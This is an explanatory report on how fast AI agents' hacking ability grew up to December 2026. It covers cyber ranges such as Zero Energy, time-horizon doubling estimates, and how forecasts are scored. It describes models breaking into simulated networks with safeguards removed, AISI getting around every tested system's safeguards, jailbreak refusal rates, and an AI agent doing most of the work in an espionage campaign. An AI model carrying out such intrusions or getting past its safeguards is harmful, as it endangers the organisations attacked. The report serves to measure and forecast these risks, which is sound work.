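# AI Hacking Ability Against the Forecasts: How Fast It Grew, What Was Predicted, and How to Track It

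## Cyber-capable agents, and what it takes for a forecast to be right

A cyber-capable agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop and can find and use weaknesses in computer systems over many steps. In 2024 the best of these agents could solve some of the easier puzzles from hacking competitions. By December 2026 two models from OpenAI had broken into a simulated, well-defended company network without human help. Throughout this period, researchers, forecasters and government agencies made predictions about this growth. Some gave numbers and dates, while others were vague. Judging who was right requires a few terms from computer security and forecasting.

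### From a flaw to an intrusion

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software that lets it use outside tools or break a job into parts. A test result therefore always reflects both the model and its scaffold, and improving the scaffold alone can raise the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold, which raised the score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model.

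*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of hacking puzzles for testing agents and describes the loop an agent follows. The model reads its memory, which holds the task and the last few things that happened, and writes a response containing one command. The scaffold runs the command on a computer, and the output goes into the memory. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

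The agent looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system. An exploit is a working use of that flaw, usually a piece of code. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes a "known" vulnerability, but it stays dangerous on any machine that hasn't been updated. These are roughly the definitions in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025.

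Finding a vulnerability, building an exploit and carrying out an intrusion are separate achievements. An agent may find a vulnerability but fail to write code that exploits it. A single exploit is rarely enough to reach the attacker's goal, because a real intrusion usually involves many machines, with a new obstacle at each one. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, estimates that a whole operation takes experts weeks or months.

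Long chains are hard because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and cannot retry, finishes the whole chain about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real agents do retry, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests how a modest gain in reliability could look to observers like a sudden new ability.

### How testers measure an agent

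The oldest common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". For example, the agent might receive the files of a small website and the address of a running copy that holds the flag. The agent scores 1 if it returns the flag and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues took 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions and rated their difficulty by the fastest human team's solving time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In August 2024, no agent could solve a task without hints if it had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

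A CTF task usually tests one skill. To test a whole intrusion, evaluators build a simulated computer network called a cyber range. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is much weaker evidence about well-defended networks than about weakly defended ones.

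Every such test has a token budget, which caps how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators set caps to keep tests affordable and comparable. The exact cap made little difference for older models because they got stuck early, but newer models keep making progress as they use more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Two people who tested that model at different budgets could disagree about whether it had crossed a danger threshold, even if both read their results correctly.

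Testers also often use a version of the model whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to help with an attack, or separate filters may block the request, which makes it harder to find out what the model could do. The results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) come from versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI warned that they do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results are still relevant to public risk because, when AISI wrote its trends report, it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

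A model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it tried, given suitable tools and budget, which is close to the definition in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). A disposition, or propensity, is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. CTF tasks and ranges mostly measure capability, because the testers tell the agent to attack. Even a perfect score on a range doesn't show whether a model is disposed to attack something that nobody told it to touch.

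### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast is scorable if two people who disagree about AI would still have to agree on how well it did. It needs a quantity, a date, a probability or a median, and a resolution rule, set in advance, for what evidence will settle the question and who will supply it. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below.

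A suitable question, invented here as an example, is *By 30 April 2026, will AISI report that a model has completed The Last Ones from start to finish in at least one of ten attempts, with no more than 100 million tokens per attempt?* The answer was yes, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did it in three of ten attempts that month. If the question had said "at least half" instead of "at least one", the answer would have been no. A newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, but AISI didn't report that until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The same 80% forecast would therefore look good or bad depending on whether the question said "one" or "half".

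AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the Zero Energy result: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the remark and adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs. The remark has some value as evidence because it comes from the head of the institute that built the test. But nobody can score it as a forecast, because it gives no date or probability, and "a lot longer" could mean three months or three years.

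Published forecasts about AI hacking come in four main kinds, and each leaves the scorer with a different job.

A survey median is the middle answer from a group of people who all answered the same question. It usually refers to a clear quantity and date, but it doesn't show how much the answers varied. A median of 2028 might come from a group that nearly all said 2028, or from one whose answers ranged from 2026 to 2040. It also matters who answered, since security professionals and career forecasters may know quite different things.

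A scenario with numbers is a story about how the next few years could go, with figures attached to dates. The figures can be very precise, but it is hard to know how seriously the authors meant them, because a scenario may describe the path they thought most likely, their median forecast, or just one path worth thinking about. A story with many parts is also less likely to come true as a whole than any one of its parts, so it is fairer to score the figures one by one.

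Official assessments tend to express probabilities in words. In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027". British government analysts use a common yardstick that ties each such word to a range of likelihoods, so a scorer can recover a rough probability. The lack of a resolution rule is a bigger problem, because someone has to decide what counts as "advanced" and as "fully automated", and whether a break-in on a simulated network counts at all, given that the assessment was about threats from real attackers. The same document warned that "technical surprise is likely", which makes it harder to call the NCSC complacent. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the projections to 2028.

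An extrapolated trend is a curve fitted to past results and continued into the future. It gives a value for any date, which makes it easy to score, but the people who fitted it may not have expected the trend to continue. AISI wrote that its own curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". One can still check whether later models landed above the curve, but it would be unfair to say that AISI forecast it and got it wrong.

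### Faster than whose expectation?

Reports that AI hacking was improving "faster than expected" became common in 2026, but the phrase is meaningful only if we know whose expectation it refers to and on which measure. A typical example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, was based on AISI's finding that two new models had beaten the institute's fitted trend. AISI had already used that trend to cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. The trend tracked the cyber time horizon, which is the length of security task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI had set that rate at 80% and the token budget at a fairly low 2.5 million, so the expectation covered only one measure under one set of test conditions.

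The surprise can shrink or reverse when the measure is real-world damage. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary by Jiwon Lim of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that AI was mostly making existing methods of attack faster and cheaper, and that attacks run by AI alone remained "largely aspirational". Limited access may be part of the reason, since Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though the attackers were using familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

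Someone who predicted in 2024 that both AI hacking ability and the harm from it would rise steeply by the summer of 2026 could easily have underestimated the ability and expected the harm too early. Averaging the two results into one verdict would hide the fact that the errors ran in opposite directions.

### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

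The score is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. The question about one complete run of The Last Ones by the end of April 2026 resolved yes, so a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for an uninformative forecast.

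Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also removes any reason for forecasters to report a probability other than the one they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, their expected score is *p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

The formula gives a range of scores when a forecast uses a probability word. A word that covered 25% to 35%, for example, would score between about 0.42 and 0.56 if the event happened. A forecast that gives only a median date is harder to score usefully, because it amounts to saying 50% by that date and so scores 0.25 whatever happens. For those forecasts, the only useful thing to report is how early or late the event came. A single question is also very weak evidence, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The usual remedy is to average over many questions, but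 ten questions that all depend on one model release are closer to one test than to ten. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could have settled many questions at once in April 2026.

### Milestones, 2024 to December 2026

In August 2024 the best Cybench agents solved puzzles that take humans up to 11 minutes. AI first solved expert-level CTF challenges in 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which soon became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished a second range. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. The Hugging Face incident, an AI intrusion at a company that hosts AI models, happened in July. In August OpenAI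 said it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, and in September it launched GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with a "Critical" rating, and the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks the same month. On 1 December AISI announced that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy.

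## Measuring progress by the length of task an agent can finish

To judge whether a milestone came early, we need a rate of progress, and a list of milestones gives only dates. Most published rates for AI hacking come from one method, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025 for software tasks, and AISI and a few others have since applied it to security tasks.

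The method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Tasks that take an expert four hours tend to be harder for an agent than tasks that take four minutes, so the length of task an agent can finish is a rough guide to its ability. The guide is rough because agents fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

### From task times to a horizon

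METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which AISI follows in outline:

1. Give each task a human time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. Run the model on every task. METR makes six attempts per task, and reviewers look at any run that may have involved cheating.
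3. Fit a curve that gives the model's probability of success at each task length.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon at that success rate.
5. Do the same for other leading models, plot their horizons against their release dates, and fit an exponential through the points.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of the logarithm of task time. One way to write it is

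P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H₅₀)^b)

where T is the human time for a task, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving gives the 80% horizon, H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. If b is 2, it has an 80% horizon of one hour. It is therefore a mistake to set one group's 50% figure beside another group's 80% figure, though their growth rates may still be comparable. As long as b stays about the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same speed. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels.

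A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is an average over a particular collection of tasks, so it can be a poor guide to any single job.

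### From horizons to a doubling time

The exponential in step 5 has a simple form:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. Turning the formula around gives the doubling time between any two points:

d = t / log₂(H/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A horizon that goes from 10 minutes to 80 minutes in 15 months has doubled three times, so d is 5 months.

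AISI's first public figures, from its trends report, are a rougher example. AISI estimated that the 50% cyber horizon was less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. That is at least a sixfold rise, or about 2.6 doublings, in roughly 29 months, so the doubling time must have been shorter than about 11 months. AISI's fitted curve, which also uses the models in between, gave roughly eight months. AISI published this as an upper bound on the doubling time, which allowed for faster growth.

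With a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.9 for a doubling time of 4.7 months. After two years the factors are 8 and 34, so people who disagree only about the doubling time d will soon have very different expectations of what agents can do.

### AISI's estimates

AISI calculates its horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI used 70 of them for comparisons over time. Only 8 of those 70 were at its "expert" level, which usually requires a person to have ten or more years of experience.

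In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task agents could finish was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it revised the figure for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Both estimates were internal at the time, and the February one became public in May. AISI also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. That estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

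The trend line is fitted to few models, so one unusual model could in principle have produced the whole result. AISI checked by removing each model in turn and fitting the line again. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This is good evidence that the result isn't a fluke from one model, but the check can't rule out a problem that affects all of them, such as wrong figures for how long humans take on the longest tasks.

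Some of the fall in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months probably comes from the two estimates starting at different dates. The trends report's series begins in early 2023, while the February estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) arrived. If growth was speeding up, a line through only the recent models would be steeper than a line through all of them, even without a sudden change between November and February.

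### Carrying 16 minutes forward

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about 6.25 months later. Starting from 16 minutes, the two doubling times give

16 · 2^(6.25/8) ≈ 27.5 minutes

16 · 2^(6.25/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

The suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested around the same time, completed five of them on every attempt. Eight hours is 30 times 16 minutes, or almost five doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, reaching eight hours would have taken until about August 2027, and at 8 months per doubling, until early 2029.

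This is an illustration, not a proper test of the trend. It starts from one model, which may sit above or below the fitted line, whereas a real projection would start from the line. Finishing six particular tasks also isn't the same as having a measured 80% horizon of eight hours. Still, the gap between 40 minutes and eight hours is too large for either problem to easily explain. AISI left open whether the two models marked a new trend.

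### Do other groups get the same rate?

Sean Peters published the first independent estimate for hacking in what he described as a rough research note, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). He applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours. He found a doubling time of about 5 months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The doubling time was close to the 4.7 months that AISI reached seven months later. But the evidence was thin because, as Peters (2025) acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons*, each model got one try, AI helped to produce many of the human times, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions.

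Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a larger study in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, the best models had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours.

METR's own figures are for software, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. In January 2026 it expanded its task set and recalculated its trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the doubling time for the 50% horizon depends heavily on the starting year: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. To match its cyber series, AISI recalculated the doubling time from METR's data using 80% success and models since late 2024. It got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview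 included.

| Source | Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, trends report | Cyber | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Peters | Cyber | About 2020 | 5 months | 5.3× |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
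| METR | Software | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| METR | Software | 2024 | 2.9 months | 17× |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

Within each group's work, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, as one would expect if progress sped up around 2024. The recent cyber estimates, from 4.7 to 5.7 months, are also reasonably close given how different the tasks were. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups tested many of the same models with the same basic method, and METR's software collection includes some security tasks.

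METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year. AISI's later reports use other measures. Its July comparison of open and closed models uses plain success rates, and its December announcement concerns a cyber range.

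Some forecasts measure task length differently. The *Security Forecast* of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress, bases its "hacking horizon" on the time a top five-person team would need, so its figures can't be converted directly into AISI's.

### The ceiling

Step 4 works only if the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. To find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, testers need tasks long enough for it to fail fairly often. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview failed none of them. When a model has almost no failures on the longest tasks, the data fit a horizon of 15 hours about as well as one of 50, and the upper error bar becomes very large.

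The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart as having a vertical axis that runs from six minutes to four days. No task in the suite takes longer than half a day, so any horizon above 12 hours comes from the assumed shape of the curve. AISI said its tasks weren't long enough to determine how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

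METR had this problem at about the same time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR would say only "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

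A result like "at least 16 hours" can still be used to score some forecasts, such as whether models would pass eight hours by a certain date, since even the bottom of METR's interval is higher than that. But it isn't enough to calculate how fast the horizon is doubling, because d depends on the ratio H/H₀ and nobody knows H.

Adding longer tasks lets METR measure more capable agents, but timing people on those tasks is expensive. METR therefore estimates most of the times, which makes its measurements less certain. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those 31 had times measured from people doing them. Faisal notes that most of the even longer tasks in the November update also have estimated times.

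Another approach compares new models with older ones, so it doesn't require knowing how long tasks take humans. AISI used it in July to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. On the narrow suite, the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, the gap was closer to seven months. This method measures the gap in calendar time, but it can't show how quickly the leading models are improving, because there are no stronger models to compare them with.

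### The token cap

Without its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI cannot calculate horizons for recent models because they succeed too often on the narrow suite. GPT-5.5, for example, solved its one remaining long task on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap.

Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the token cap lowers their scores more than older models' scores, and the fitted doubling time is probably too long. AISI's simple scaffold also lowers scores.

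In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That is 3.4 times as long, or about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate of 5.7 months per doubling. Part of the gain may come from retrying the tasks, because a model that fails a task once will sometimes pass it on another try even with the same budget.

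### Errors in the human times

AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed results for the six longest tasks. How much could errors in these times change the results?

If every task time is wrong by the same factor, the horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change because the error cancels out in H/H₀. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this with a reanalysis of METR's software data that allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and guessed times where nobody had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of two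 hours could be as short as 52 minutes or as long as 4.6 hours.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the estimates are right for 16-minute tasks, but the "eight-hour" tasks really take an expert four hours. The increase between them would then be 3.9 doublings instead of 4.9, and the true doubling time would be about a quarter longer than the calculated one. AISI has the fewest timed results for these longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias in METR's data, where stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks and made them look shorter than they are. That error would have the opposite effect and understate progress.

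### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

On an exponential trend, going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 models. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily after that, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improves a little can therefore move through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and its horizon will seem to jump.

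Nobody has published the same analysis for AISI's suite. If hacking tasks behave similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes falls in the flat stretch, and some of the fast growth around that time would reflect how easy that stretch is to cross. The flat stretch would not explain Mythos Preview's success on tasks of eight hours and more, which are well beyond it.

The choice of tasks matters too. METR's January revision kept most of its old tasks, yet the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes, along with smaller ones and a somewhat different set of models, shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Curve-fitting choices matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out tasks longer than eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%, and suggests that the 80% figures may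 be about 20% too low.

A computer can check the answers to all these tasks. For software, horizons on everyday work appear to be far shorter. Faisal quotes calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about their own work. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. METR's trend implied horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The gap may be smaller for hacking than for office work, because an agent can usually check for itself whether an exploit works. Other parts of a real attack, such as avoiding detection or deciding which machine to attack next, are harder to check. The narrow suite doesn't test a whole intrusion, and AISI left its cyber ranges out of the horizon calculation because it had only two in May 2026.

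## Measuring progress by simulated networks and working exploits

A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out an attack across a network, which AISI's narrow suite does not. In a CTF task, the agent gets files that are guaranteed to contain a flaw worth finding. On a range it has a whole network and a broad goal, so it must choose where to start, use what it finds on one machine to reach the next, and change course when an approach fails. An agent that is good at each separate skill can still fail, for example by repeating an attack that didn't work.

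Other tests require working exploits against real software. These tests cover a much smaller part of an attack than a range does, but the flaws are real.

### How testers score a range

The simplest score is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the end. AISI also counts the steps an agent completes, which shows progress before any model finishes. For its newest range, it reports time and cost as well.

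Counting steps and counting completed runs can lead to different conclusions. In AISI's April 2026 test on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The next best model, the older Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps, close to the average for Mythos Preview's failed runs.

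Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. A rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 could therefore be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about 5% of the time.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

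AISI's first two ranges are undefended. On both, the agent starts with access to the network, and AISI left a weak route for it to find. The Last Ones is an attack on an ordinary office network. Cooling Tower adds operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint, or version, of the model had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The first Cooling Tower completions are better evidence of improvement than the higher success rate on The Last Ones, for the reason given above. Anyone who tracked only new model releases would have missed the change.

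The Last Ones also gives a hint about time horizons beyond the narrow suite's 12-hour ceiling, because AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. A model that finishes it more than half the time might have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. But this is a single task on a weakly defended network, and the budget of 100 million tokens was 40 times the cap AISI uses when it measures horizons. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

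In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models or to show a trend.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices. Constantin reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

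The biggest change from the earlier ranges, where a route through was guaranteed to exist, was that AISI planted none in Zero Energy. Any route had to come from mistakes the builders had missed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models found a route in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
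|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

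GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, took a little over a third of the older model's time and cost about 40% as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Those figures appear in many headlines, but the typical run took about three times as long.

Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A fairer comparison would be with the time a team of human attackers would need. AISI estimated that time at 20 hours for The Last Ones but has given no estimate for Zero Energy.

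The five months matter for judging AISI's expectations because two models solved the range the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 adds that the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. But AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results don't give a rate of progress.

AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the network, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, all of which was new behavior on its ranges. This makes it less likely that the models succeeded just by working through a list of familiar techniques.

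GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### From a simulated network to a real company

Three conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what it can tell us about real companies, and each limits a different conclusion.

The safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's monitoring also has many chances to notice an intrusion that takes many hours. But 8.5% of the requests to Astra still got through, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

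The condition matters less for anyone who can use a model without safeguards, such as someone who has stolen it. Open-weight models are the larger long-term concern, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. If the best open models stay about seven months behind closed models on cyber ranges, as they were in July, one would match September's GPT-6 Astra around April 2027.

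Zero Energy also had no active defenders. Its automated controls could block an action, but nobody was watching for alerts, disconnecting machines or resetting passwords. So the test doesn't measure whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access while people tried to remove it. These conditions are closer to those at a small firm with nobody on duty overnight. An alert security team would have plenty of time to respond during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours.

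Some evidence suggests that stealth has improved less than other skills. On a set of short evasion tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. The whole set has only 22 tasks across three subjects, so this is weak evidence, but it concerns the skill that Zero Energy could not test.

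The third condition was a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do after a first breach, but poor evidence of whether they could get in from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

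Other features of the range could have raised or lowered the models' results. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also less to exploit. The models also had no internet access, which most attackers would have. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' abilities under the range's conditions, but it doesn't mean they would do at least as well against a company with active defenders.

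Most real attackers haven't needed anything like Zero Energy. Martin reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, together with software written for authorized security testing. The NCSC said the tools gave attackers "no new capability". The April result on The Last Ones may be the more relevant warning for a company with poor security.

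### Working exploits against real software

A range is artificial, even when its builders plant no route. Exploit tests use flaws in programs that people actually run.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. An AI agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must write an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and prove that it works by recovering a hidden flag. A second AI agent then checks that the attempt used the intended flaw.

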